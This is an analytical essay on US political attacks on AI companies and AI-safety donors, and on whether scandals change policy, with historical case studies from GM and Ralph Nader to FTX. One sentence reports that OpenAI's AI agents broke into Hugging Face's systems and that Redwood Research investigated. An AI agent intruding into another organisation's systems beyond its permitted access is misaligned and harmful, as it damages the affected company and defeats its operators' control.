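# Political backlash against AI companies and funders, and whether it changes AI policy

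## Who is under attack, and how an attack could change policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy consists of the laws, standards and official promises that govern how companies build and sell AI systems. In the United States, two well-funded groups have tried to shape it. Technology companies and their investors have mostly pressed for a single set of light national rules. Advocates and philanthropists who fear severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it, have pressed for strict rules. Since 2023, journalists, politicians and rival lobbyists have attacked both groups, usually by tracing their money.

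Political backlash means organised or widespread hostility from voters, politicians or parties towards a company, an industry or a donor. Sometimes it leads to new laws, as in 1906, when public disgust at the meatpackers led to American food regulation, but it can also produce none. The AI case is harder to interpret than most because two opposing camps both face hostility, and each gains from hostility towards the other.

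### The companies and investors

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, is the most visible organisation favouring light regulation of AI. Fortune (2025) reported at its launch that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among its backers. The network planned to spend $100 million supporting industry-friendly candidates of both parties and to oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Its position matched that of David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Donald Trump on AI and cryptocurrency.

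Critics attack Leading the Future's donors as much as its proposals. In April 2026 the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026) published a letter urging Democrats to disavow the network. The signatories objected that "Donald Trump's biggest backers" were funding the network and that it ignored public concern about AI's effects on children, workers and communities.

### The safety advocates and their donors

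The chief donor on the other side is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and had "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety, starting in 2015. It also funds malaria vaccines, lead removal, farm animal welfare and campaigns to build more housing.

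Many of the people Coefficient Giving supports belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when two Oxford philosophers started a pledge to give away at least a tenth of one's income. Many adherents later took jobs at the leading AI companies because they believed advanced AI could destroy humanity unless someone found a way to keep it obedient. After changing its name, Coefficient Giving told the movement's members that it would keep funding their organisations.

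Sacks gave the attack on these donors its best-known slogan in November 2025, when he argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had produced public distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) summarised this as an alleged $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. The billionaires named were Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a partisan report from Bull Moose Project, counts $135 million in political donations from Moskovitz's side, all of it to Democrats. On the left, Jacob Davis argued in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that the movement's money increasingly ends up with other effective altruists.

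AI safety groups do receive substantial funding, and Coefficient Giving advertises its part in building the field, but that doesn't mean the worry about AI is fake. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, granted that many well-funded groups spread warnings about AI, but argued that industry insiders and political groups were themselves promoting the campaign against those groups.

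The two pools of money also overlap more than the attacks suggest. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit, to help investigate how its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic complete their stock market listings. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their share prices.

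### Why Anthropic is in both groups

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a large AI company. In October 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its revenue was running at $7 billion a year, up from $1 billion nine months earlier. The company also lobbies for regulation. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups that oppose them. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which would make them major donors.

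In September 2026, a memo by a Trump political adviser circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the adviser placed Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, among the builders of the effective altruist network. The adviser used the phrase "The Anthropic knot" for a set of ties that included Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. Both Amodeis deny belonging to the movement.

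A different suspicion is regulatory capture, in which an industry, or one firm in it, shapes rules for its own benefit. In *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (Kempf, 2026), Culpepper, an Oxford political scientist, voices a mild version of it, saying that Anthropic does ask for regulation but that Amodei "wants it on his terms".

We therefore can't infer much about policy from hostility to Anthropic until we know what the critic objects to. A voter who resents a rich technology company may want more laws, while an official who resents a safety lobby wants fewer.

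### Super PACs, hidden donors and the contest between states and Congress

Much of this money reaches politics through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. A super PAC has to publish its donors' names. A 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code, generally does not have to. If a donor gives to the nonprofit and the nonprofit pays for political work, the public sees only the nonprofit's name, so Americans call this dark money.

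The safety side uses the arrangement too. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) with ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes this as awkward for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Someone writing an exposé (a report that reveals hidden conduct, funding or ties) can therefore find material on either side.

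The two camps often fight over preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress finds it harder to pass laws than states do. Both the House and the Senate have to pass a bill before the president can sign it, and a minority of senators can usually block it by filibuster unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, for example, but 20 states have, and California's is by far the strongest. Culpepper says that technology companies couldn't defeat the California law, so they promoted weaker ones elsewhere, and that Amazon wrote Virginia's.

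An industry facing many state AI laws has reason to prefer one mild federal law. Tech Oversight objects that preemption would wipe out state protections for children, workers and consumers before Congress had replaced them.

### From scandal to statute

*Billionaire Backlash* (2026), by Culpepper and Taeku Lee of Harvard, is the fullest recent account of how public anger gets past these obstacles. It starts from the premise that organised companies usually get their way because regulation is technical and few voters follow it, which Culpepper calls "quiet politics". In *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, he defined a scandal for Gultasli as corporate wrongdoing that becomes public and that people care about.

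The sequence begins when someone reveals the wrongdoing. The press then has to keep covering it until people know about it and know that everyone else does too. This matters, Lee explained to Grossmann (2026) in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, because discontent with corporate power is widespread but scattered, and ordinary elections give it little outlet. A scandal gives all those people something to react to at the same time. It also reduces a complicated subject to one question, such as whether a bank cheated its own clients, and makes people angry.

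Anger brings out what the political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinion, meaning views that people hold but that stay politically inactive until an event activates them. Lee thinks politicians fear latent opinion because routine polls do not show how much of it there is. Culpepper thinks the views mostly exist before a scandal, though the scandal also combines loose complaints into something people can state. He and Lee base this partly on survey experiments with real news stories.

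Public anger is most likely to change policy when a bill is already before the legislature or a ballot measure is ready for voters. It also needs a policy entrepreneur, someone who has a proposal ready and pushes it through while the public is paying attention. Some policy entrepreneurs hold office, as Margrethe Vestager did as the European Union's competition commissioner, and others come from outside government, like Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer behind California's privacy law.

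When a bill comes to a vote, legislators may switch sides without changing their views. In April 2010, Republicans were blocking a bank reform bill when Senator Carl Levin confronted Goldman Sachs executives with their own emails about selling bad investments to clients. Republicans ended the blockade within days. Opposing the bill had become too politically damaging, though "no-one in Congress changed their minds on the substance", according to a book quoted in Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026).

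Culpepper and Lee expect such victories to be partly undone as companies regroup and lawmakers trim the rules. Culpepper also concedes that some regulation passed in anger is bad.

### When the mechanism fails

Three conditions limit the theory. One is whether the issue is "hard", meaning that most people have no settled view of it, or "easy", meaning that they react to it at once, often along party lines. These terms have little to do with technical difficulty. A scandal can change opinion on a hard issue. American opinion on climate change was already settled by 2015, when reporters revealed that Exxon's scientists had modelled global warming decades earlier, and the revelation changed no national policy.

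A scandal also has less influence when the public associates the villain with a party. Lee prefers corporate scandals to political ones because most people do not think of Google or Wells Fargo as Democratic or Republican. But conservatives knew Bankman-Fried as a large Democratic donor. After FTX collapsed, 31% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. Cryptocurrency was a hard issue, since over 70% of respondents said they knew little about it, so a scandal on a hard issue can still divide people by party.

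The remaining condition is timing, meaning that a bill is ready when the scandal breaks. Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about surveillance rescued a privacy bill that was already in the European Parliament. The Obama administration had no bill ready. By the time it did, officials had consulted the technology companies so closely that the proposal amounted to self-regulation, and it failed.

*Prospect*'s reviewer doubts that the mechanism still works. The book's best examples are at least ten years old, and the media have splintered further since. California's 2018 privacy law is a partial answer to that doubt, but a single state is a smaller test than Congress. Lee told Grossmann that if one pooled every scandal, the average effect "might not be that big". He and Culpepper set out to show what scandals can do, rather than what they are likely to do. Lee also told Simon in an interview, *In wake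 of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy*, that racial division can smother a scandal just as party division does.

Culpepper nonetheless expects the theory to hold for AI. Majorities on the left and the right want regulation, and politicians have so far ignored them, which fits the description of latent opinion. He predicts "big AI regulation" if an AI system goes wrong in a military setting or the investment boom ends in a financial crisis.

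I would put less weight on that forecast than he does, for reasons his own theory supplies.

Both camps are trying to link their opponents to a political party. Tech Oversight's letter ties the industry's money to Trump, and a source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodies an ideology at odds with Trump's "America First" agenda. If voters accept those labels, the next AI scandal could divide them along party lines, as FTX did. AI has not fully become a partisan issue yet. In The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, Zach Graves, who heads a technology think tank on the right, says AI policy divides each party internally.

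The other difficulty is that Culpepper and Lee wrote about anger at companies, while half of the AI backlash is aimed at people who want to regulate companies. In Culpepper and Lee's scheme, safety advocates are the natural policy entrepreneurs, with bills already drafted. An attack that makes these advocates unwelcome in legislators' offices could remove the people who would turn public anger into law without reducing that anger.

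### Standing, agenda and outcome

Backlash can change a group's standing, meaning how far policymakers treat it as a credible and acceptable source of advice. The usual signs are whether the group gets invitations and meetings, and whether its donations are refused. When Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump in 2026, White House officials advised against it. One of them told Curi and Caputo the reason was that "Dario's a little too weird".

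An attack can also change the agenda, meaning the questions that legislators and officials are working on, which shows up in hearings and new bills. It can also change the legislative outcome, meaning whether a bill passes and in what form, or whether it is vetoed, blocked or never put to a vote.

A change in one need not lead to a change in the next. Members of Congress proposed about 200 food safety bills between 1880 and 1900, and every one failed. Senators of both parties berated Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 over the misuse of users' data, but no federal privacy law followed. In the Goldman Sachs case, the outcome changed even though nobody's view of the bill did. An advocate could also lose all standing while the cause stays on the agenda because other people have taken it up.

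### Five directions for AI policy

Culpepper predicts that anger at AI companies will lead to stricter safety laws, because legislators will find it too politically risky to vote against binding rules on the most advanced systems. Enacted statutes would be evidence for this, as would bills that gain votes after a scandal without being weakened.

Anger might instead lead legislators to focus on other harms. In current survey work, Culpepper finds that Americans "really hate" data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. People also worry about jobs, children and electricity bills. Laws on those subjects would count as AI regulation but might not address the dangers that safety advocates care about.

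Backlash could also discredit the advocates. Forlini describes the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI "before it hardens into legislation". This would work only if legislators rejected the proposals along with the people who made them. Public concern may make that less likely. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

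In a party deadlock, both parties would be angry, but at different targets, and neither could get the votes for a federal law. That would leave AI policy to the states, unless Congress or the courts stopped them.

Finally, companies and officials might respond to the anger with voluntary promises. A pledge to test models or hire auditors lets a government show that it has acted, and burdens a company less than a statute with penalties. The pledge may lead to a law, or it may reduce the public attention needed to pass one.

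## Scandals that were followed by new laws, 1965 to 2020

A law passed after a scandal might have passed anyway. In all four of the best-known cases since the 1960s, someone had proposed a law before the public became angry. We can test the scandal's effect by comparing the proposal as it stood beforehand with the law that legislators passed.

### General Motors and the car safety act of 1966

Road accidents killed 49,000 Americans in 1965. The federal government set safety rules for trains, ships and aircraft but left cars to the states, more than half of which had no vehicle inspection law. Carmakers blamed drivers and roads. Ford had advertised a model with a package of safety features in 1956, and when the car sold poorly, the industry concluded that safety didn't attract buyers.

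Abraham Ribicoff, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965. According to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), his subcommittee took on the lawyer Ralph Nader as an unpaid consultant. That November Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He argued that drivers would always make mistakes, so manufacturers should build cars that protect people in a crash. He singled out the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors (GM) car that he said was prone to spin out of control and roll over. Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021), a history for the Federal Highway Administration, reports that Nader's book sold steadily but not spectacularly.

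GM's investigation of Ralph Nader then turned his book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, into a bestseller. Shortly before publication, the company had hired a lawyer, who hired private detectives to find something discreditable about Nader. They asked his friends and relatives why he was unmarried and, because his parents came from Lebanon, whether he was anti-Semitic. On 11 February 1966, the day after Nader first testified, two men came looking for him at the Capitol, and a suspicious guard alerted the police. When Senator Ribicoff's chief counsel heard about it, he told the senator, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

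Reporters soon published the story. On 9 March GM admitted to what it called a "routine investigation" and denied any harassment. On 22 March its president, James Roche, apologised to Nader before Ribicoff's subcommittee on national television. Nader sued, and the case revealed a secret recording of GM's lawyer briefing the lead detective. The lawyer said GM wanted something on Nader "to get him out of their hair, and to shut him up". The company settled in 1970 for $425,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

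Voters could judge GM for sending detectives after its critic, Ralph Nader, without the some engineering knowledge they needed to judge the Corvair. Roche told the senators he feared people would now conclude that GM did not care about safety. The attack also raised Nader's standing, which GM had meant to damage, by turning a little-known author into a sought-after witness.

A car safety law was probably coming even without the GM scandal. Ribicoff's hearings had been running for a year with support from both parties, and President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress his own bill on 2 March, a week before GM's admission. But Johnson's bill was mild, allowing up to six years for federal standards and requiring no new safety features before the 1970 models. The act he signed on 9 September ordered the government to issue standards by the end of January 1967, and carmakers had to meet them in their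 1968 models, as Time's *Autos Set for Safety* reported that month. It also banned the sale of cars that fell short, let inspectors into factories and made manufacturers tell owners about defects. The trade paper Automotive News wrote that the law was "much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months ago". The Senate passed its version by 76 votes to 0, and the House approved the final text by 365 to 0.

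The scandal over GM's detectives following Nader most likely made a coming law tougher and sped up its passage, but it does not explain all of that difference. Ribicoff attacked Johnson's timetable because it would put 50 million unregulated cars on the road, an objection that would have been just as valid without the scandal. Still, Ribicoff's own counsel expected the news to help strengthen the bill, and the bill then became stronger at every stage.

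The act is still the basis of American car safety regulation, but officials now use it differently. The agency it created, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began by writing design rules. By the mid-1980s it had largely switched to recalling defective cars, according to Mashaw and Harfst in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. It had suffered heavy losses when courts reviewed its rules before they took effect. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, they attribute the switch to this legal environment and not to pressure from carmakers. By the mid-1980s, seat belts, collapsible steering columns and shatterproof windscreens were standard equipment. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, credits the legal changes with saving more than 3.5 million lives by 2014.

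### Goldman Sachs and the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was the largest reform of American finance since the Great Depression. The House had passed its version in December 2009, but in April 2010 Senate Republicans were filibustering to keep the bill from reaching debate. Culpepper told Grossmann that public anger over the bank bailouts had lost some of its focus by then and "had to be reignited".

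Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which could compel companies to hand over documents. Goldman Sachs gave it about two million emails, apparently assuming that nobody would get through them. Levin's staff read them and found employees discussing Timberwolf, a collateralised debt obligation (a bundle of loans sold to investors in slices), which one employee called a "shitty deal". Goldman expected the mortgage market to fall and was selling its clients the kind of debt it wanted to get rid of.

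Goldman argued that its clients were experienced investors who could make up their own minds. This was a serious argument about how investment banks work, but it came across badly on television. When Levin asked the bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, how he felt about his colleagues' language, Viniar said it was an unfortunate thing to put in an email. *The Art of the Shitty Deal* (Culpepper and Lee) found that the hearings gave the American media a clear story and made Goldman and its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, the face of finance.

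The Republican blockade collapsed within days, and President Barack Obama signed the act in July. Some reform would probably have passed without Levin, because the country had just been through a financial crisis, the House had already voted, and Senate Democrats were one vote short of the 60 they needed. The hearing also came eleven days after the federal securities regulator sued Goldman for fraud, so it was not the only bad news about the bank that month. Culpepper and Lee argue that Republicans gave way because they did not want to be seen defending Goldman, but they built their theory partly on this case.

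The argument that the hearing influenced the law's contents is stronger. As the bill moved through the Senate, it became much stricter about proprietary trading, in which a bank trades for its own profit rather than for its customers. Levin also worked on that part of the bill. The emails had shown a bank profiting at its clients' expense, which was nearly the same conduct the provision addressed.

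The bill exempted community banks because it could not have passed Congress otherwise. In 2018, during Trump's first term, Congress released more banks from some of the requirements, including Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. Culpepper and Lee expect this kind of partial reversal after any victory like the bill's passage.

### Edward Snowden and the EU's data protection regulation

The European Commission proposed the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012. The proposal required companies to get people's explicit consent before collecting their data and set fines of up to 2% of worldwide income. The Commission drafts EU laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have to agree on a final text.

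Technology companies lobbied the Parliament and hired people who knew it from inside, according to *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018). Erika Mann, who led Facebook's team, had been a member for 15 years. The American government lobbied on the same side. By May 2013 the committee in charge had received more than 3,000 amendments and had postponed its vote. Digital rights activists judged that 1,263 of the amendments would weaken privacy and 943 would strengthen it (Hildén, 2019, *The Politics of Datafication*). Some members had copied passages from lobbyists' papers word for word. On 29 May Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member steering the bill, said that all the Parliament was doing was "to water down existing law".

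Nine days later, The Guardian and The Washington Post published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from the servers of Microsoft, Google, Facebook and other American companies. By Rossi's count, coverage of internet privacy tripled in leading newspapers in the five largest EU countries.

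The leaks exposed government spying, while the GDPR mostly dealt with businesses. DigitalEurope, a trade association, complained that the Commission was confusing the two and that governments were the greater threat to privacy. This was a reasonable point, but it came from companies whose servers had been the source of the data and who had been allied in Brussels with the government doing the spying. Supporters of the GDPR immediately linked it to the leaks. Viviane Reding, the justice commissioner, called PRISM "a wake-up call" and presented the GDPR as Europe's answer. Conservative members whose group had resisted the bill began asking for a clause against American surveillance.

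On 21 October 2013 the committee approved a strengthened text by 49 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to SCL's *Data Protection Reform After LIBE* (2013). The full Parliament voted 621 to 10 the following March, according to Ermert's *European Parliament decides for single data protection standard* (2014).

Few scandals have been followed by such a clear change, and Rossi concludes that the Snowden leaks saved the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Their effect was smaller than that, partly because the Commission's draft was already close to what privacy groups wanted. Laurer and Seidl (2020), in *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, attribute this to European data protection institutions, which had strengthened privacy advocates inside the Commission well before 2013. They agree with Rossi that the leaks then kept the text from being weakened.

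The other qualification is that the Council negotiated largely in private and paid much less attention to the outcry. Hildén compared the successive drafts and found that where the Council and the Parliament wanted different changes, the Council usually won. The final text dropped the rule that all consent must be explicit and loosened the limits on how much data a company may gather. But the maximum fine rose to 4% of worldwide turnover, and one article, which restricts giving Europeans' data to foreign authorities, resulted directly from the Snowden affair.

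The EU was going to replace its data protection rules whatever Snowden did, but his leaks reversed the direction of the Parliament, one of the two bodies that had to agree on them. That probably mattered more than Hildén's comparison suggests. If the Parliament had kept weakening the draft, the Council would have had no negotiating partner asking for stronger protections.

The GDPR became law in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. French regulators soon used it to fine Google €50 million, about four hours of the company's revenue by commentators' estimates. The United States, where the leaks originated, passed no equivalent law.

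### Cambridge Analytica and California's privacy laws

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Facebook had let outside developers obtain the personal data of millions of its users. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was one of the recipients. Congress had no privacy bill close to passing, but California could pass its own law, and its constitution lets citizens put a proposed law directly to the voters if they collect enough signatures.

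Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was already organising such a measure. By Culpepper's account, he wanted to leave behind more than houses. Politicians in Sacramento could hope that his measure would fail until the scandal, after which they assumed it would pass. They preferred to enact their own law because the legislature could amend it later, and they did so unanimously in June 2018. In return, Mactaggart withdrew his measure.

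Companies immediately began pressing for amendments. Mactaggart concluded that voters were still angry, and in 2020 he put a new measure of more than 50 pages on the ballot. The legislature could amend it only to strengthen privacy. About 56% of voters approved it.

The industry then promoted its own, weaker privacy laws in other states, and in Virginia a legislator introduced Amazon's text as his own. Utah's and Iowa's laws are the weakest. Technology companies had reason to worry that California's privacy law would become the national standard in practice, as the state's limits on car exhaust had been for years. It might not if enough states adopted weaker laws.

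It is unclear how much Cambridge Analytica contributed to this. Mactaggart had started without it, and the 2020 vote came two years after the story broke, which suggests that most California voters may have supported privacy rules all along. Culpepper reads the same vote as a sign that the anger had lasted, and the figures fit either view. The scandal's influence is easier to see in the legislature, which had little reason to hurry unless it expected to lose at the ballot box. But that inference about legislators' motives again rests mainly on Culpepper's account.

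On paper, California's 2020 measure is the most durable of the American reforms, because its author had watched companies try to weaken the 2018 law and wrote in limits on how legislators could change the new one. Those limits bind only California's legislature, so Congress could still preempt the measure with a federal privacy law.

### What the four cases have in common

A proposal was already under consideration when each of these scandals broke, as Culpepper and Lee's condition about timing requires. Johnson's car bill was a week old when GM confessed, and the GDPR had been in the Parliament for well over a year when Snowden's documents appeared. The scandals changed how strict the laws were and how soon they passed, but because the proposals already existed, the objection that the law was coming anyway is always partly right.

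The public also had someone to blame. GM, Goldman and Facebook were household names, and in Europe the NSA scandal also discredited the companies whose data the agency had taken. In a 2016 survey experiment, Culpepper and Lee found that people who read about Blankfein as the face of banking wanted more regulation than people in the control group. The offence did not have to match the harm that the law addressed. GM's offence was hiring detectives, but the law that followed was about car safety, and the GDPR was not mainly about espionage.

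The sponsors worked on their issues for longer than the press covered them. Culpepper said that such people share tenacity, and that it helps to be "a little bit crazy". Ribicoff had promoted traffic safety as governor of Connecticut, and had then held hearings for a year before anyone was caught following Nader. Albrecht defended the GDPR even when he thought he was losing. Mactaggart won, saw companies trying to undo his victory and started again.

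The parties were barely divided in three of the cases. No member of Congress voted against the final car safety bill, no California legislator opposed the 2018 privacy law, and the European Parliament was nearly unanimous. But only three Republican senators voted for the final version of Dodd-Frank. Neither party was willing to defend Goldman Sachs in public in 2010, and because the Democrats were just short of 60 Senate votes, that was enough to let the bill through.

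## Scandals that changed no law or helped the industry, 2013 to 2025

Four scandals between 2013 and 2022 drew heavy coverage in the United States but did not lead to the federal rules reformers wanted. One of them, the collapse of FTX, came less than three years before the crypto industry's biggest victory in Congress.

### Snowden and American privacy law

Edward Snowden's leaks led Congress to pass the USA Freedom Act in 2015, which stopped the National Security Agency from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The act restrained the government but not companies, which could still gather as much personal data as before.

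President Obama was in a weak position to promote an American version of the GDPR because he was responsible for the NSA, the agency Snowden had exposed. European politicians could blame Washington, but Obama's officials had to explain why the NSA had tapped the German chancellor's phone. Obama had endorsed a list of consumer privacy principles in 2012, but his administration did not publish a draft bill until February 2015, twenty months after the first leaks.

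By then the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, was trying to repair relations with the technology companies. Culpepper told Grossmann that Pritzker would not proceed without consulting "affected interests", by which he thinks she meant the companies. The draft bill let companies write codes of conduct for their own industries. Privacy groups rejected it as too weak, and the companies disliked it because they wanted no law, so it reached Congress with almost no supporters.

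In Europe, anyone could compare the lobbyists' amendments with the Commission's published text. American officials consulted the companies before publishing their text, so voters never had a stronger version to defend. A tougher bill might well have failed in Congress anyway, because Republicans controlled the House throughout this period and the Senate from January 2015.

### Exxon's climate forecasts

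In 2015, InsideClimate News revealed global warming forecasts that Exxon had made in the late 1970s. According to an account on Skeptical Science, Exxon had modelled its research division on Bell Labs and had worked on the problem with universities and the Department of Energy. Culpepper says the company's forecasts were as good as any government scientists had. But in its lobbying, Exxon stressed how uncertain the science was.

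Campaigners hoped the story would do to oil companies what internal documents had done to cigarette makers. Louaillier and McKibben (2015) argued that it should compel world leaders to shut the industry out of climate policy. Prosecutors in New York and Massachusetts followed the tobacco precedent and subpoenaed Exxon's records. But Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and The Nation's *Democrats to Exxon* reported that Democrats could arrange little more than an unofficial forum.

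Years later, Culpepper and Lee showed coverage of the scandal to people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States and then asked them about climate policy. Readers in the three European countries wanted more regulation and said climate change mattered more to them personally. American Democrats also wanted more regulation, but American Republicans did not change their minds. The coverage did not make climate change more important to Americans of either party.

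Republican and Democratic voters held similar views on climate change in the early 1990s. Party leaders then took opposing positions, and the voters followed. By 2015, a Republican could accept that Exxon had misled the public and still reject climate rules because Democrats wanted them.

Culpepper's other explanation is that Americans had less anger at oil companies for a scandal to activate. Polling supports this. *Fossil fuel messaging has won over Republican voters, poll reveals*, a Guardian story republished by e-mc2.gr, described a YouGov survey in which about 90% of Republicans and about half of Democrats felt neutral or positive towards Exxon and Shell. Most Republicans opposed holding oil companies accountable even after the pollsters told them the companies had knowingly deceived the public.

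Republicans did respond to a different question in *Oil and Gas Companies Have Too Much Power*, a poll by the progressive polling group Data for Progress. They became more likely to agree with the title after reading what an Exxon lobbyist had said about the company's influence in Washington. The two polls are compatible, since someone can resent a company's power without wanting the law its critics propose.

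More evidence about the companies' conduct could not solve this problem. Democrats won the House in 2018 and held official hearings the next year, where Representative Jamie Raskin accused the industry of a "decades-long denial campaign" (Common Dreams, 2019). According to later testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Shell and General Motors had similar knowledge by 1975. New York took Exxon to trial in 2019 and lost. The large climate law that Congress passed in 2022 relied mainly on subsidies, and no Republican voted for it.

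### The Facebook documents and the Kids Online Safety Act

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of internal documents to The Wall Street Journal and to Congress. In some of the company's research, teenage girls said that its app Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. That October Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Four months later the two senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

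KOSA's central clause, a "duty of care", would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harms from design features such as endless feeds. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. House Republican leaders said they feared it would restrict free speech, and the American Civil Liberties Union, not usually their ally, opposed it for similar reasons.

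The Facebook scandal met most of Culpepper and Lee's conditions. Everyone knew the company, neither party wanted to defend it, and Blumenthal and Blackburn were persistent. They had no bill ready when the documents appeared, but despite the delay, the Senate passed KOSA almost unanimously. The bill then stalled in the House, where leaders could block it by not scheduling a vote. No member had to vote against a bill to protect children, whereas the Republicans who blocked Dodd-Frank in 2010 had to do so in recorded votes.

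House Republicans then wrote their own version, as part of a package called the KIDS Act. It had no duty of care, and Democrats objected that it would stop states from passing stronger laws. In March 2026 a committee approved it by 28 votes to 24, with every Democrat opposed, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. The committee's leading Republican and Democrat later agreed on a compromise, which still had no duty of care. PYMNTS, a financial news site, described the compromise as setting minimum national standards that states could exceed. A week before the House voted, MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Blumenthal had called the revised bill "dead in the Senate".

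The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. This was the full House's first vote on children's online safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The package would give minors' accounts the strictest privacy settings by default and require safeguards for minors who use AI chatbots. Its supporters can reasonably say that this is more than the House had done before. But Blackburn and Blumenthal, who wrote KOSA, called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (*Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026).

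By then the bill had also become part of a different negotiation. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*, House leaders expected the White House to support the KIDS Act, possibly in return for their later help in overriding state AI laws.

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved Blumenthal and Blackburn's bill and sent it to the Senate floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The House and Senate must still agree on one text before this Congress ends in January 2027, or both bills will expire. Haugen's documents still affect the agenda five years after she testified, but Congress has not enacted the duty of care.

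### FTX and two explanations for one fraud

FTX was the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange in early 2022, worth more than $32 billion. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November that year. Sam Bankman-Fried had diverted customers' money to his own trading firm, and FTX owed up to $8 billion to more than a million creditors. John Ray, who had managed what was left of Enron before taking over FTX, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

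Cryptocurrency was a hard issue, and voters of both parties blamed Bankman-Fried. In a poll soon after FTX collapsed, 70% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans thought he should be convicted. But he had been the second-largest individual donor to the Democrats in the 2022 elections. He was also a celebrated supporter of effective altruism, a connection that critics of AI safety later exploited.

Culpepper, Lee and their colleagues had already surveyed people in six countries about regulation and politics, and were monitoring Twitter and Google searches for a corporate scandal big enough to study. After FTX collapsed, they surveyed 2,036 of the Americans in their sample again between 22 November and 5 December 2022, and 1,679 of those people once more in March 2023. In the first survey after the collapse, 66% picked out FTX from a list of events as one that had been in the news.

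The researchers compared people who knew about the scandal with people who didn't, adjusting for differences such as income and news consumption. This design reflects how people learn about scandals in real life, but it cannot rule out that those who follow financial news were already different. So in March and April 2023 the researchers also ran an experiment, randomly assigning 968 other Americans to read either a news story about FTX or a neutral one about the business strategy of Office Depot, a stationery chain.

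The table gives the difference in support for regulating cryptocurrency, measured on a five-point scale.

| Comparison | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about FTX in late 2022, against did not know | +0.08 | +0.19 | −0.21 |
| Read the FTX story in 2023, against read the neutral story | +0.11 | no effect | +0.23 |

On average, both studies found a small rise in support for regulation, though the first result is only marginally significant. Reactions differed by party. In the real world, Democrats who knew about FTX were more in favour of regulation than other Democrats, while Republicans who knew about it were less in favour than other Republicans. In the experiment, only Republicans moved towards regulation, and those who identified most strongly with their party moved the most.

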